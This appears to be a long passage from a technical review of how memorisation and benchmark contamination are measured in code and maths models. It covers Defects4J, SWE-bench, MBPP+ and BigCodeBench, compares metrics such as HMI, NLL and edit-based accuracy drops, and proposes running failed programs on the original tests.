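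During training, LiMem rose while the share of solved puzzles that the model failed after an edit fell. Both can happen because LiMem is that share multiplied by accuracy. For example, a model that solved 20% of its training puzzles and failed 80% of those after an edit would have a LiMem of 0.16. If it later solved 90% and failed 55% of those, its LiMem would be about 0.50.

| Invented model | Solved as given | Of those, failed after an edit | LiMem | Solved consistently |
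|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 20% | 80% | 0.16 | 4% |
| Late in training | 90% | 55% | 0.50 | 41% |

LiMem has tripled, but the share of puzzles the model solves both before and after an edit has grown tenfold. Stopping training early to keep LiMem low would therefore produce a worse model.

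## Do different measures agree about the same benchmark?

Program repair is useful for comparing measures of memorisation because researchers have applied several of them to the same benchmark. In this task, a model receives faulty code and writes a *patch*, a change intended to fix it.

The benchmark is Defects4J, first released in 2014, which contains 854 bugs from mature Java projects. Each comes with the developers' fix, which serves as the reference solution, and a test that fails because of the bug. Researchers usually count a patch as successful if it compiles and passes the project's tests.

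### Signs that models have seen Defects4J

Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, found 80% of the projects behind Defects4J in the Stack, the source-code corpus that several code models trained on. A project can be in the corpus without a particular fix, so they also tested nine open models on the fixed files. They used two measures:

- **Negative log-likelihood (NLL)** is lower when a model finds the code more predictable.
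- **5-gram accuracy** is the share of five-token runs that a model reproduces exactly when given the preceding code.

The comparison data were recent Java projects and GitBug-Java, a set of 199 bugs from 2023 that was designed to avoid overlap with training data.

Defects4J was more predictable than either of the other Java sets for all nine models, but the size of the gap varied widely. CodeGen-Multi, the oldest model, had an NLL of 0.15 on Defects4J and 0.85 on the recent projects, and its 5-gram accuracy was 82% against 48%. For one bug, it reproduced a long passage of the fixed file, including the programmers' comments. Llama 3.1 70B had a much smaller gap in 5-gram accuracy, 51% against 41%.

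These results are good evidence of exposure to the files, but weaker evidence of exposure to the fixes. A fix usually changes only a few lines, so a model that had memorised the faulty version of a file would score almost as well on the fixed one.

### Repeating the original fix

Comparing a model's patch with the developers' fix tests recall more directly. In *Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, Kong, Cheng and Xie (2025) used a prompt that encouraged models to recall their training data. For over 78% of the bugs that the models corrected, the patch was identical to the developers' fix.

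That figure is a share of only the bugs the model corrected. If a model corrected 100 of Defects4J's 854 bugs and 78 of those patches matched the benchmark's fixes, it would have reproduced 9% of all the fixes. The model was also prompted to recall fixes, so the figure doesn't show how often it recites one when asked only to repair the code.

Exact matches with the developers' fix are particularly common on Defects4J, where they made up 78.83% of GPT-3.5's correct patches and 87.42% of CodeLlama-7B's. But a match doesn't necessarily mean the model memorised the fix, because many bugs have an obvious one. If a loop stops one item too early, a programmer who has never seen the project may change `i < n` to `i <= n`, just as the developers did.

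One way to deal with this is to treat the question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model has *not* memorised the fix. Researchers look for an event E that would then be very unlikely:

$$\Pr(E \mid \text{not memorised}) \le \alpha,$$

where α is a small number chosen in advance. If E occurs, they reject the null hypothesis. An exact match qualifies as such an event if the fix is long or peculiar, but not if it changes one operator in the obvious way.

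A stricter measure counts how often a model gives the original fix after researchers have altered the faulty code so much that this fix should no longer appear. In one such test, GPT-3.5 still gave exactly the original fix for 81.82% of bugs and CodeLlama-7B for 88.24%. These percentages presumably refer to bugs that the models had already fixed in their original form. They can't be shares of all 854 bugs, since even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a later and stronger model, solved only 409 of them in a separate experiment.

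This is the closest equivalent in program repair to failure under high similarity. It also avoids a weakness of the Harmful Memorization Index, because a correct adaptation can be very similar to the old solution but can't be identical to it. The strength of the evidence depends on the alterations, though, because if an altered function still contains the same faulty line, the same one-line fix may still be right.

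Most existing memorisation detectors did worse than guessing in this setting, with an AUROC below 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen memorised item than to a randomly chosen unmemorised one. The detectors probably failed because the events they test for happen too often without memorisation. For instance, code can be highly predictable to a model just because it is routine. If the unmemorised items are more routine than the memorised ones, a detector that relies on predictability will give the unmemorised items higher scores.

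### Editing the code without changing its behaviour

De Koning and colleagues tested seven models on Defects4J before and after natural, meaning-preserving edits to the faulty functions. They prompted each model ten times per version of a bug and calculated the share of prompts that produced a working patch. The average success rate fell for every model, by between 4.01 and 15.98 percentage points (the paper labels these figures as percentages). GPT-4o's rate fell from 65.93% to 61.92%, a relative loss of 6%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 35.08% to 19.11%, a relative loss of 46%.

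The averages include only bugs that a model solved at least once in their original form. As with iHMI, selecting for past success lowers the second score even if the edits have no effect. If a model has an independent chance p of success on each prompt, the expected drop from selection alone is

$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)^{10}} - p.$$

For p = 0.05, the selected bugs have an average success rate of 12.5% in the first ten prompts and 5% in the next ten, a drop of 7.5 points. StarCoder2 went from 13.89% to 6.11%, so selection could explain its whole drop. But the formula never gives a drop of more than 10 points, so selection can't fully explain Llama's larger one. Prompting the models another ten times with the unedited bugs would have shown how much of each drop came from selection.

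The results on GitBug-Java suggest that selection had little effect on the strongest models. De Koning and colleagues selected its bugs in the same way, and the success rates of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o rose slightly after the edits. This is consistent with memorisation having caused the drops on Defects4J. However, the comparison includes only 37 solvable bugs for Claude and 17 for GPT-4o. GitBug-Java also may not be entirely new to these models, because its bugs date from January to October 2023 and both models' training data runs to about the end of that period.

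De Koning and colleagues then used the NLL measure from Ramos and colleagues to check whether the edits did more harm on files that were more familiar to a model. Among the more familiar half of the files, greater familiarity (lower NLL) went with larger drops in all four open models. The rank correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.40, and the highest, for StarCoder2, was not statistically significant. Familiarity therefore explains only a small part of the differences between bugs. In three of the four models, the drops grew again on the least familiar files, which suggests that edits also cause failures when a model's predictions are uncertain.

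Djiré and colleagues reached a different conclusion using their sensitivity score, which measures the largest single fall in performance as edits get stronger. Defects4J scored 0.2 to 0.4, while the other repair benchmarks, QuixBugs and ConDefects, scored 0.5 to 0.8. Djiré and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to generalise from Defects4J instead of memorising it.

The comparison with QuixBugs only weakly supports that reading. Zhou and colleagues found every QuixBugs task in StarCoder's training data, so a benchmark can look less memorised than QuixBugs and still be heavily contaminated. In addition, Djiré and colleagues measure performance by edit distance from a reference answer. If the reference keeps the original variable names, a correct patch that uses the renamed variables scores worse, especially in short programs like those in QuixBugs.

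They acknowledge that low sensitivity could even result from memorisation, if Defects4J fixes are so common in the training data that models recite them despite small edits.

### Which disagreements are real?

The findings on Defects4J look less contradictory once it is clear what each number describes.

| Method | Finding | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|
| NLL and 5-gram accuracy | More familiar than other Java code to all nine models | Whole files, mostly code that the fix didn't change |
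| Exact match | 79% and 87% identical to the developers' fix | Correct patches only |
| Exact match after altering the code | Original fix repeated for 82% and 88% of bugs | Presumably bugs already fixed |
| Natural edits | Success fell by 4 to 16 points | Bugs solved at least once |
| Random renaming | Sensitivity of 0.2–0.4, lower than other repair benchmarks | Largest fall between two edit strengths |

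The high match rates and small drops in score don't conflict. A model could reproduce the developers' fix for 80% of the bugs it solves and still lose only 4 points when the code changes slightly, because it may recognise the bug despite the edits or be able to work out the same fix without recalling it.

The low sensitivity to renaming is also compatible with the losses that De Koning and colleagues found. In their experiments, renaming rarely did much harm unless they combined it with structural changes. The most consistently harmful edit replaced a chain of `else if` conditions with nested `if` statements. Djiré and colleagues only renamed variables, so they would have missed this effect.

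Ramos and colleagues and De Koning and colleagues disagree about individual models. They tested four of the same open models, although Ramos and colleagues used the base versions and De Koning and colleagues used versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | NLL: Defects4J / GitBug-Java | 5-gram accuracy: Defects4J / GitBug-Java | Drop after edits to Defects4J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.38 / 0.56 | 64% / 53% | 8.31 points |
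| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 / 0.79 | 44% / 38% | 15.98 points |
| StarCoder2-7B | 0.58 / 0.66 | 51% / 47% | 7.78 points |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 / 0.61 | 56% / 52% | 6.91 points |

Gemma shows the clearest familiarity with Defects4J by both measures, but Llama lost the most points, almost twice as many as Gemma. Greater sensitivity to changes of any kind explains Llama's loss better than greater memorisation does. Nearly all the edits hurt Llama's performance, and of the four models it had the weakest correlation between familiarity and loss.

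### Recall and renaming on SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified raises the same questions for newer models. Its tasks require an agent (a model that can run commands and edit files) to find and then fix a bug in a large Python project.

To find evidence of recall, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task. GPT-5 had the reference fix and 15 turns to vary its approach. Other models judged how much each answer revealed and whether GPT-5 had given too much away. OpenAI published the clearest examples but no overall rate.

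Some examples are stronger evidence of memorisation than others. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number, which contains no clue about the fix, yet it produced the corrected pattern for checking usernames in Django, a web framework. It is very unlikely to have guessed this. GPT-5.2 received a hint that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. It wrote the exact condition in the fix, which also checks for a missing password. A programmer could have guessed the username check from the hint, but the password check was harder to guess.

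Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated how often models recalled benchmark tasks. They revealed each task's description piece by piece, and human experts looked for correct details that the model had not yet received. Every model showed evidence of recall on more than 65% of tasks and recalled part of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%.

The 65% includes tasks where a model only named an affected file or function, which it may have inferred from the description. The best models can identify the faulty file from the description alone in up to 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with up to 53% for projects outside SWE-bench. The gap is consistent with memorisation, but models can often name the right file even in projects the benchmark doesn't cover. The 18% is better evidence of recall, although models could also guess some patches.

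Chen and colleagues also changed the projects in ways that preserved their meaning. They reworded the descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions, and rewrote code near the bug.

| Model | Tasks solved, original | After all changes | Drop from renaming alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 7.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 6.4 points |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points |
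| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | Not tested |

The Gemini result covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of recall, so its larger drop isn't comparable with the others.

Renaming caused most of the loss for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, but did little harm by itself on Defects4J. This is probably because the tasks differ. De Koning and colleagues gave the model the faulty function, whereas a SWE-bench agent has to find it, and familiar names help it do that. More than 80% of the agents' extra actions went into exploring the project. In one Django task, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37, though it eventually submitted the same patch.

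The loss therefore partly measures familiarity with the project rather than recall of the fix. A programmer who knew Django well would also work more slowly if someone had renamed its parts. Some new names are misleading too. For example, `QuerySet`, which represents a set of database results, could become `LedgerSuite`.

To check whether the changes simply made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the changes. This supports the memorisation explanation, but only weakly. The model lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and the same proportional loss here would have been four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide.

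A model can also raise its score through recall without copying the fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered Django adding this parameter in about version 4.1. It could use that fact to write its own patch, which a search for copied code might not detect.

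OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026. Its search for recall found fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But in a later audit, OpenAI noted that the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models or growing exposure to the tasks could explain the rise, and the scores alone can't separate the two.

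### Why definitions can reverse the ranking

Even with full control over the training data, different definitions of memorisation can rank the same texts in opposite orders. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, trained Mistral-7B on strings from an artificial language with a known grammar. They measured how badly the model predicted each string (its *loss*) after every pass through the training data, and compared three definitions:

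- **Recollection-based:** the model has memorised a string once its loss falls below a fixed threshold, such as 0.2.
- **Counterfactual:** its loss is lower than that of a model trained for just as long without the string.
- **Contextual:** its loss is lower than the *lowest* loss that the model trained without the string reaches at any point.

The contextual definition is the strictest of the two that use a comparison model. It allows for everything that the model could have learned about the string from the rest of the language. The score is

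$$\text{mem}(s) = \frac{L^*_{\text{without}}(s) - L_{\text{with}}(s)}{L^*_{\text{without}}(s)},$$

where L*_without is that lowest loss and L_with is the loss of the model trained on the string. If the result is negative, the string doesn't count as memorised. Two invented strings show how the ranking can change.

| Invented string | Lowest loss without it | Loss with it | Below 0.2? | Contextual score |
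|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pattern | 0.25 | 0.15 | Yes | 0.40 |
| Rare pattern | 1.00 | 0.40 | No | 0.60 |

The fixed threshold counts only the common string as memorised. But the model could predict that string fairly well without training on it, and training made a bigger difference to the rare string.

Ghosh and colleagues found this reversal in practice. With the fixed threshold, Mistral memorised the most frequent of three strings first, after 6 passes, and the two less frequent ones after 10 and 12. The other two definitions gave the opposite order. Frequent strings share more of their grammar with the rest of the training data, so the model could learn to predict them from other strings. The reversal didn't occur in every artificial language, but the measures also gave different starting points for memorisation in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Bengali.

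Training on more strings increased recollection-based memorisation but decreased the other two kinds, because the model became better at predicting strings it had not seen.

The same distinction applies to bug fixes. A routine change from `<` to `<=` is like the common string, because a model may produce it exactly without having seen that fix. The Django password check is more like the rare string. An exact-match count gives both fixes the same weight, while a contextual score would give more weight to the Django check, because the model was less likely to produce it without having seen it.

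Duplicate copies of a fix also complicate the comparison. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) explains that the memorisation researchers find in generated text is mostly of near-duplicated text, whereas a counterfactual measure tends to pick out rare information. If a Defects4J fix has dozens of public copies, removing one from the training data would barely change a model's ability to reproduce it, so the fix would have a low counterfactual score even if the model recited it every time.

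## Does the score measure recall or a general failure to adapt?

A model that solves a task but fails a similar one may have repeated its old solution. It may also have failed because the wording changed, because the new problem was harder, more unusual or faulty, or because it missed a detail, as it might in any task. The Harmful Memorization Index (HMI) multiplies similarity to the old solutions by the relative accuracy drop (RAD), and all of these other causes can raise RAD. Whether HMI measures recall therefore depends on how much of the drop they explain and whether the similarity factor filters them out.

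### Wording

Wording alone can cause a failure. Karmakar and colleagues gave Codex variants of "Fizz Buzz", an exercise that asks whether numbers are divisible by two given factors, and wrote some of the factors as words. Codex sometimes read "twenty-three" as a subtraction, a mistake that doesn't come from recalling an old solution.

Chen and colleagues tested for this in the October 2026 version of their paper by comparing the general Qwen models' losses on the nearby tasks with those on originals that GPT-5 had only reworded.

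| Benchmark | Mean RAD, reworded tasks | Mean RAD, nearby tasks |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 0.054 | 0.459 |
| MBPP+ | 0.000 | 0.118 |

If the effects add up, rewording accounts for about an eighth of the drop on BigCodeBench and none of it on MBPP+. This estimate may be too high, since a reworded task has new phrasing throughout, while a nearby task keeps most of the original text. It could also be too low, because a model that has memorised the original can fill in whatever a reworded description leaves unclear, which it can't do for a new requirement.

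This is good evidence against wording as the main cause, but it isn't evidence for recall. The old answer is still correct for a reworded task, so a model that reproduces it will pass. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was trained for 20 passes on a set of tasks and their solutions. It then solved 82.3% of those tasks, 81.4% of the paraphrases and 42.9% of the nearby versions. This model had certainly trained on the tasks, and its RAD of 0.011 for paraphrases and 0.479 for nearby tasks was much like the BigCodeBench figures. Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained on Knights and Knaves puzzles, whose memorisation scores were higher when an edit changed the logic than when it changed the language.

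A model that had no memory of the tasks but was bad at handling new requirements would produce the same pattern. The rewording control can't distinguish recall from this general failure to adapt, and Chen and colleagues call HMI only a diagnostic of behaviour.

### Difficulty and unusual requirements

Reviewers rated 11% of BigCodeBench's nearby tasks as harder than the originals, but this can't explain most of the drop by itself. The 32-billion-parameter general Qwen model solved about 502 of the 1,140 originals and 308 of the nearby versions, a net loss of 194. If the harder tasks were otherwise typical, the model had solved the originals of about 55 of them. Failing all 55 nearby versions would account for just over a quarter of the loss.

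But a task can be harder for a model without looking harder to a person. In MATH-Perturb, Huang and colleagues found the reverse, problems that looked harder to people but were easier for a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 20 of the 279 versions written to be hard but failed both the original problem and its easy variant. After inspecting such cases, Huang and colleagues concluded that the annotators' idea of difficulty didn't match what the models could do, though some of the 20 may also be luck. A reviewer's rating of "similar in difficulty" is therefore weak assurance that two programming tasks are equally hard for a model.

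One partial remedy is to keep harder tasks separate, as *DS-1000* (2022) does. It distinguishes edits that leave the reference solution unchanged, edits that change it, and rewrites meant to be harder even for human programmers. A version of Codex lost 3.4% on the first kind and 9.0% on the second, and did much worse on the third. On numpy-100, a set of exercises copied far more often across the internet, edits caused a drop much larger than 9.0%. This is consistent with recall, because more copies give a model more chances to memorise, but the two sets of problems also differ in other ways. Chen and colleagues could similarly report HMI only for the pairs that reviewers rated as equally difficult.

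A better control keeps the new logic and removes the familiar setting. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* tests models on "unpuzzles", which are famous puzzles changed to make them trivial. For 64 of these, it adds a version with the same trivial logic but a different story. Every model did better with the new story, sometimes better than on the original puzzle. If the models had been unable to do the reasoning, they should have failed both versions of the unpuzzle.

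The size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers chose unpuzzles that models had failed. Models will tend to do better on any fresh version of such a puzzle, even if familiarity plays no part. The test would have been more convincing if the researchers had written both versions before running any model.

The same design would work for code. A nearby task could ask for the k smallest numbers in a list, worded much like the famous original, and a second version could ask for the k cheapest flights in a timetable. A model that fails only the first probably does so because of the task's resemblance to the original, not because it can't do the programming.

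Some nearby tasks are also unusual. For example, programmers often convert a number to binary but rarely want the digits in reverse order. A model that returns the digits in the normal order may be following common practice rather than recalling the benchmark task.

*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in linguistics. It uses 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad in which the solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. The researchers altered the examples and looked for answers that a model couldn't have derived from the altered version. Such an answer may be the published solution, recalled from training, or it may come from applying the patterns of widely used languages to an unfamiliar one. The paper doesn't separate these explanations, but suggests new puzzles in extinct languages as one way to do so. For code, the equivalent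 would be a pair of newly written tasks, one ordinary and one with an odd requirement. The odd requirement would explain the loss in accuracy if models lost as much between those two tasks as they do between a benchmark task and its nearby version.

### Faulty tasks and overlooked instructions

Faulty nearby tasks are a serious concern on MBPP+, where the losses are small. The 14-billion-parameter general model lost a net 11 tasks out of 378, so 11 faulty tasks whose originals it had solved could produce its entire RAD. Human reviewers rejected about nine pairs at the first attempt, so GPT-5 makes errors at roughly that rate before correction, and reviewers won't find every bad test by reading a task. On BigCodeBench, faults would have to account for 194 lost tasks, or 39% of those the 32-billion-parameter model had solved. That seems unlikely, since a majority of reviewers had approved the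 tasks.

Comparing models would help find the faults. A nearby task that at least one model passes is probably usable. If every model fails a task, including strong ones that solved the original, someone should check its tests by hand before counting the failures as evidence.

Weak instruction-following is harder to rule out. A model that follows long descriptions poorly may miss the changed requirement, whether or not it has seen the original. Results in the March 2025 version hint that this matters. The basic Llama-3.1-8B solved 17.3% of the original tasks and 13.3% of the nearby ones, a relative loss of almost a quarter. The Instruct model, which Meta had trained further to follow requests, solved 40.7% and 42.0%, with no loss. However, the basic model's loss was only nine tasks, and the extra training improved more than instruction-following.

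If inattention is the cause, a model should also miss details in tasks that have no well-known original, especially when the descriptions are as long as BigCodeBench's.

### Does similarity filter out the other causes?

HMI is supposed to discount these failures because a model that misreads a task or can't solve it is not particularly likely to write the old program. This only works if the similarity factor provides information about recall.

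When two HMI values are compared, the change splits exactly into two parts:

$$\frac{\text{HMI}_2}{\text{HMI}_1} = \frac{\text{Sim}_2}{\text{Sim}_1} \times \frac{\text{RAD}_2}{\text{RAD}_1}.$$

Program similarity doesn't change the ranking of the four Llama models on BigCodeBench. Llama-3.1-8B ranks first, followed by Llama-4-Maverick, Llama-4-Scout and Llama-3.1-70B, whether by HMI or by the loss of accuracy (RAD) alone.

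Elsewhere, similarity accounts for most of the change.

| Comparison on BigCodeBench | HMI | RAD | Implied similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Qwen-2.5, from 14 to 32 billion parameters | Up 36% | Up about 5% | Up about 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Up 153% | Up about a fifth | Roughly doubled |

The larger Qwen model lost almost the same fraction of its accuracy as the smaller one. Its HMI is higher mainly because its programs, including those that pass, look more like the reference solutions. A stronger programmer might well write code closer to the reference, so the 36% rise is poor evidence that the larger model recites more.

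The result for SFT has the same weakness, since the model may only have picked up the benchmark's coding style. If a model's RAD stays at 0.4 after SFT while its average similarity rises from 0.2 to 0.4 solely because of this change in style, its HMI doubles from 0.08 to 0.16 even though there are no additional failures.

Benign similarity therefore re-enters the index whenever a model loses any accuracy at all. How much depends on RAD, because

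$$\frac{\partial\,\text{HMI}}{\partial\,\text{Sim}} = \text{RAD}.$$

At the mean RAD of 0.118 on MBPP+, raising average similarity by 0.1 adds about 0.012 to HMI. At the mean of 0.459 on BigCodeBench, it adds 0.046, almost four times as much. Every Qwen and Llama model with a published score on BigCodeBench lost some accuracy, so higher similarity would raise HMI for all of them.

The similarity factor still helps discount failures with unrelated code, but if HMI rises only because similarity rises, the increase may reflect just a change of style.

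### What happens when the training data is known?

Researchers can test whether a score responds to recall by teaching a model the answers and checking if the score rises. The March 2025 version does this with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 226 MBPP+ tasks. That version's score rises with lost accuracy and with any shift from the new solutions towards the old ones.

| | Before training | After 10 passes | After 20 passes |
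|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks solved | 61.5% | 65.4% | 82.3% |
| Nearby tasks solved | 44.2% | 36.7% | 42.9% |
| Similarity to old solutions | 0.157 | 0.295 | 0.499 |
| Similarity to new solutions | 0.230 | 0.217 | 0.234 |
| March 2025 score | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.428 |

The score more than quadrupled, and about four fifths of the increase came from similarity. The programs for nearby tasks were closer to the new solutions before training but much closer to the old ones afterwards, even though the model was given the new descriptions. This is good evidence that the March 2025 score responds to recall when there is a lot of it.

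After 20 passes, the model solved 97 nearby tasks, down from 100. The gap widened mostly because it solved 47 more originals. Learning the answers made the benchmark score less representative of the model's ability, but hardly reduced its ability on the nearby tasks.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on the nearby tasks fell from 42.0% to 26.5% after 40 passes. It also got worse at unrelated tasks, going from 20 solved to 4 on 57 MBPP+ tasks that Chen and colleagues had kept out of the training. The descriptions of those tasks were unchanged, so there was no altered requirement for it to miss. At least part of its loss on the nearby tasks therefore probably came from general damage to its programming ability, even though its programs had also become far more similar to the old solutions.

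Two further experiments with the Qwen model show that the score doesn't simply follow what the model has just learned. In one, the researchers trained it on the *nearby* tasks and their new solutions. Recall of that material should have raised its accuracy on those tasks and moved its programs towards the new solutions. Its accuracy stayed at about 44%. Similarity to the new solutions rose from 0.230 to 0.301, but similarity to the old ones rose more, from 0.157 to 0.397. The training may have drawn out solutions that the model already knew from its original training data, but memory of the new training material can't explain the result. The figures may contain a mistake, because the paper gives the same two similarities, 0.499 and 0.234, for a run on a mixture of original and nearby tasks as for 20 passes through the originals.

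In the other experiment, the researchers used *direct preference optimization*, which here trained the model to prefer the new solution to the old one. The score fell from 0.100 to 0.022. Accuracy on the nearby tasks rose by only 4 percentage points, while accuracy on the originals fell by 15. The gap closed mostly because the model got worse at the original tasks, so the lower score didn't mean it had become much better at adapting.

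### Training problems against test problems

Teaching a model the answers shows that a score can detect recall, but not how much of an ordinary model's score comes from it. For that, researchers need tasks that the model has seen and comparable tasks that it hasn't, with the same kind of edit applied to both. Any extra difficulty from the edit should affect the two groups about equally. The effect of exposure is then the difference between the two losses:

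$$\left(\text{Acc}_{\text{original}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{edited}}\right)_{\text{seen}} - \left(\text{Acc}_{\text{original}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{edited}}\right)_{\text{unseen}}.$$

MATH-Perturb comes close to this design. Of its 279 problems, 164 come from the MATH benchmark's training set and 115 from its test set, and Huang and colleagues report accuracy separately for each. The last column shows the results of applying the formula to the simple edits, which leave the original method usable.

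| Model | Training problems: original / simple / hard | Test problems: original / simple / hard | Extra loss on training problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3% / 7.3% / 4.9% | 5.2% / 7.8% / 7.0% | 27.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1% / 35.4% / 11.0% | 24.4% / 26.1% / 8.7% | 11.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% / 61.0% / 37.8% | 64.4% / 63.5% / 41.7% | 7.0 points |
| o1-mini | 93.9% / 93.3% / 79.3% | 94.8% / 97.4% / 77.4% | 3.2 points |
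| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.8% / 57.3% / 38.4% | 67.0% / 60.0% / 39.1% | −1.5 points |

MetaMath solved 53 of the training problems but only 12 after simple edits, while the number of test problems it solved rose from 6 to 9. Added difficulty can't explain the drop, because the same kind of edit did no harm on the test problems. Llama shows a weaker version of the same pattern. After the edits, it lost 16 of the 74 training problems it had solved and gained 2 test problems. For Llama alone, chance could account for a good part of the difference.

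Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost slightly more on the test problems than on the training problems. Either exposure to the training problems didn't cause its loss, or it had been exposed to both sets. The design assumes that developers used the benchmark as intended, which outsiders can't check for a private model.

RAD may not measure only recall on the hard edits. Llama lost 76% of its accuracy on the training problems, but it also lost 64% on the test problems. For o1-mini and Claude, the relative loss was slightly larger on the test problems. Most of the loss from hard edits would therefore probably have occurred without exposure to the training problems, and the harder mathematics explains it better.

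Having the original solution in the prompt doesn't necessarily hurt. When Huang and colleagues included the original problem and its solution, Claude solved 49.5% of the hard versions, compared with 40.9% with a random example from the same branch of mathematics and 38.7% with no example.

Xie and colleagues found that a model could adapt to changes in some of the puzzles it had trained on but not others, so exposure doesn't determine the outcome for an individual task. They took training puzzles that the model had solved, and labelled each one "memorised" if the model failed it after an edit and "reasoned" if it didn't. A simple classifier could partly predict the label using only features such as the length and vocabulary of the puzzle, its worked solution and the model's response. Its AUROC was 0.63 for Llama-3-8B and between 0.63 and 0.79 for GPT-4o-mini, where 0.5 is guessing. Using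 Llama's internal activity raised the AUROC for that model to 0.70. If length and vocabulary help to predict the "memorised" label, the label may partly reflect how difficult a puzzle is.

Neither version of the code paper compares scores on tasks used in training with scores on held-out tasks. In March 2025, the researchers wrote close variants of the tasks they had trained on, but not of the 57 they had held out. In October 2026, they measured HMI after SFT only on tasks left out of training, so the rise in HMI reflects something more general than recall of those tasks.

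The same SFT experiment could help separate recall from a general failure to adapt if the researchers also calculated HMI on nearby versions of the trained tasks. If HMI rose to 0.18 for both trained and untrained tasks, recall of particular solutions would have added nothing. If it rose to 0.40 for the trained tasks but 0.18 for the untrained ones, the difference of 0.22 would roughly estimate recall's contribution.

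Even then, it would be hard to distinguish recalling a solution from relying on a habit. In a revised version of their study of functional memorisation, Meeus and colleagues looked for near-duplicates of each Python function in the training data of OLMo-3-32B. Functions whose logic the model had reproduced in different words had on average 83 near-duplicates in meaning, but fewer than one in text. Functions whose logic and wording it had not reproduced had about 14 near-duplicates in meaning. The model may therefore have learned the logic from dozens of similar programs rather than recalled it from a single source.

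### The rectangle task

The March 2025 version labels Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's failure on the rectangle task as memorisation, although the model's program contains a new algebra mistake. The program calculates the missing side from the perimeter but omits a division by two.

Another result in the paper casts doubt on the label. The researchers trained the model on the original tasks, including this one, and it still gave the same wrong program. If recall of the old solution had caused the error, we might expect more training on that solution to bring the model's answer closer to the old one.

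When the model was trained instead on the nearby tasks, or on a mixture of nearby and original tasks, it multiplied the perimeter by the side, which looks like the old answer. Chen and colleagues correctly call this mathematically meaningless, but it is also the old program applied to the new inputs. The table shows what each program returns for a perimeter of 14 and a side of 3.

| Program | Result |
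|---|---|
| Correct solution to the nearby task | 12 |
| Old solution, which multiplies its two inputs | 42 |
| Model before training, and after training on the originals | 24 |
| Model after training on nearby or mixed tasks | 42 |

All the model's programs fail the nearby task, so pass@1 scores them the same. Only the last program gives the old solution's answer. That program came from the runs that included the nearby task, so even this match is not straightforward evidence that the model had memorised the original during training.

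### Running the failed program on the old task

Chen and colleagues could automate the comparison of 24 with 42 by running every program written for a nearby task on the original task's tests as well. They already have unit tests for both tasks in each pair. If both tasks take the same inputs, the only change needed is to update the function's name in the original tests where it differs.

| Nearby tests | Original tests | What happened |
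|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | The model adapted to the change |
| Fail | Pass | The model solved the old task instead |
| Fail | Fail | The model made a different mistake |
| Pass | Pass | The tests don't separate the two tasks |

The check depends on suitable inputs. The first decagonal number and the first dodecagonal number are both 1, so a test on n = 1 can't show which formula a program uses, while a test on n = 3 can. Researchers should therefore keep only the inputs on which the two reference solutions disagree. If f_old and f_new are those solutions and p is the model's program, a suitable measure is

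$$\text{old-answer rate} = \frac{\left|\{x \in D : p(x) = f_{\text{old}}(x)\}\right|}{|D|}, \qquad D = \{x : f_{\text{old}}(x) \ne f_{\text{new}}(x)\}.$$

A program that still calculates decagonal numbers has a rate of 1. A program that makes a mistake in the new formula and uses 5n² − 3n has a rate of 0 over the whole numbers above 1, even though its code is almost the same as the old solution's.

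Without this restriction, some faulty attempts at the new task would pass the old tests. Suppose the old task is to check whether every item in a list equals a given value, and the new task is to do the same while ignoring case. A program might convert the list to lower case but forget to convert the value. It fails when the value is "Blue", but it passes any old test that contains only lower-case words, so it looks like the old solution. On a list of "Blue" and "Blue" with the value "blue", the old solution returns False, while both the new solution and the faulty program return True. That input belongs in D, and the faulty program's output on it shows that the model had responded to the new requirement.

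Neither version of the code paper reports such a check. The October 2026 version prints ten pairs in which a Qwen model passed the original task and failed the nearby one, but it omits the failed programs, so readers can't do the check themselves.

Related research suggests that the check would often disagree with similarity. Meeus and colleagues ran each model-written program and the original function from the training data on the same set of about ten inputs, and counted a match if at least 80% of the results agreed. Text similarity missed 92.2% of the functions that this method flagged, and 66.9% of the functions that text similarity flagged didn't behave like the original. With false alarms limited to 1% of the non-matching programs, the text measures found between 26% and 29% of the programs that matched in behaviour.

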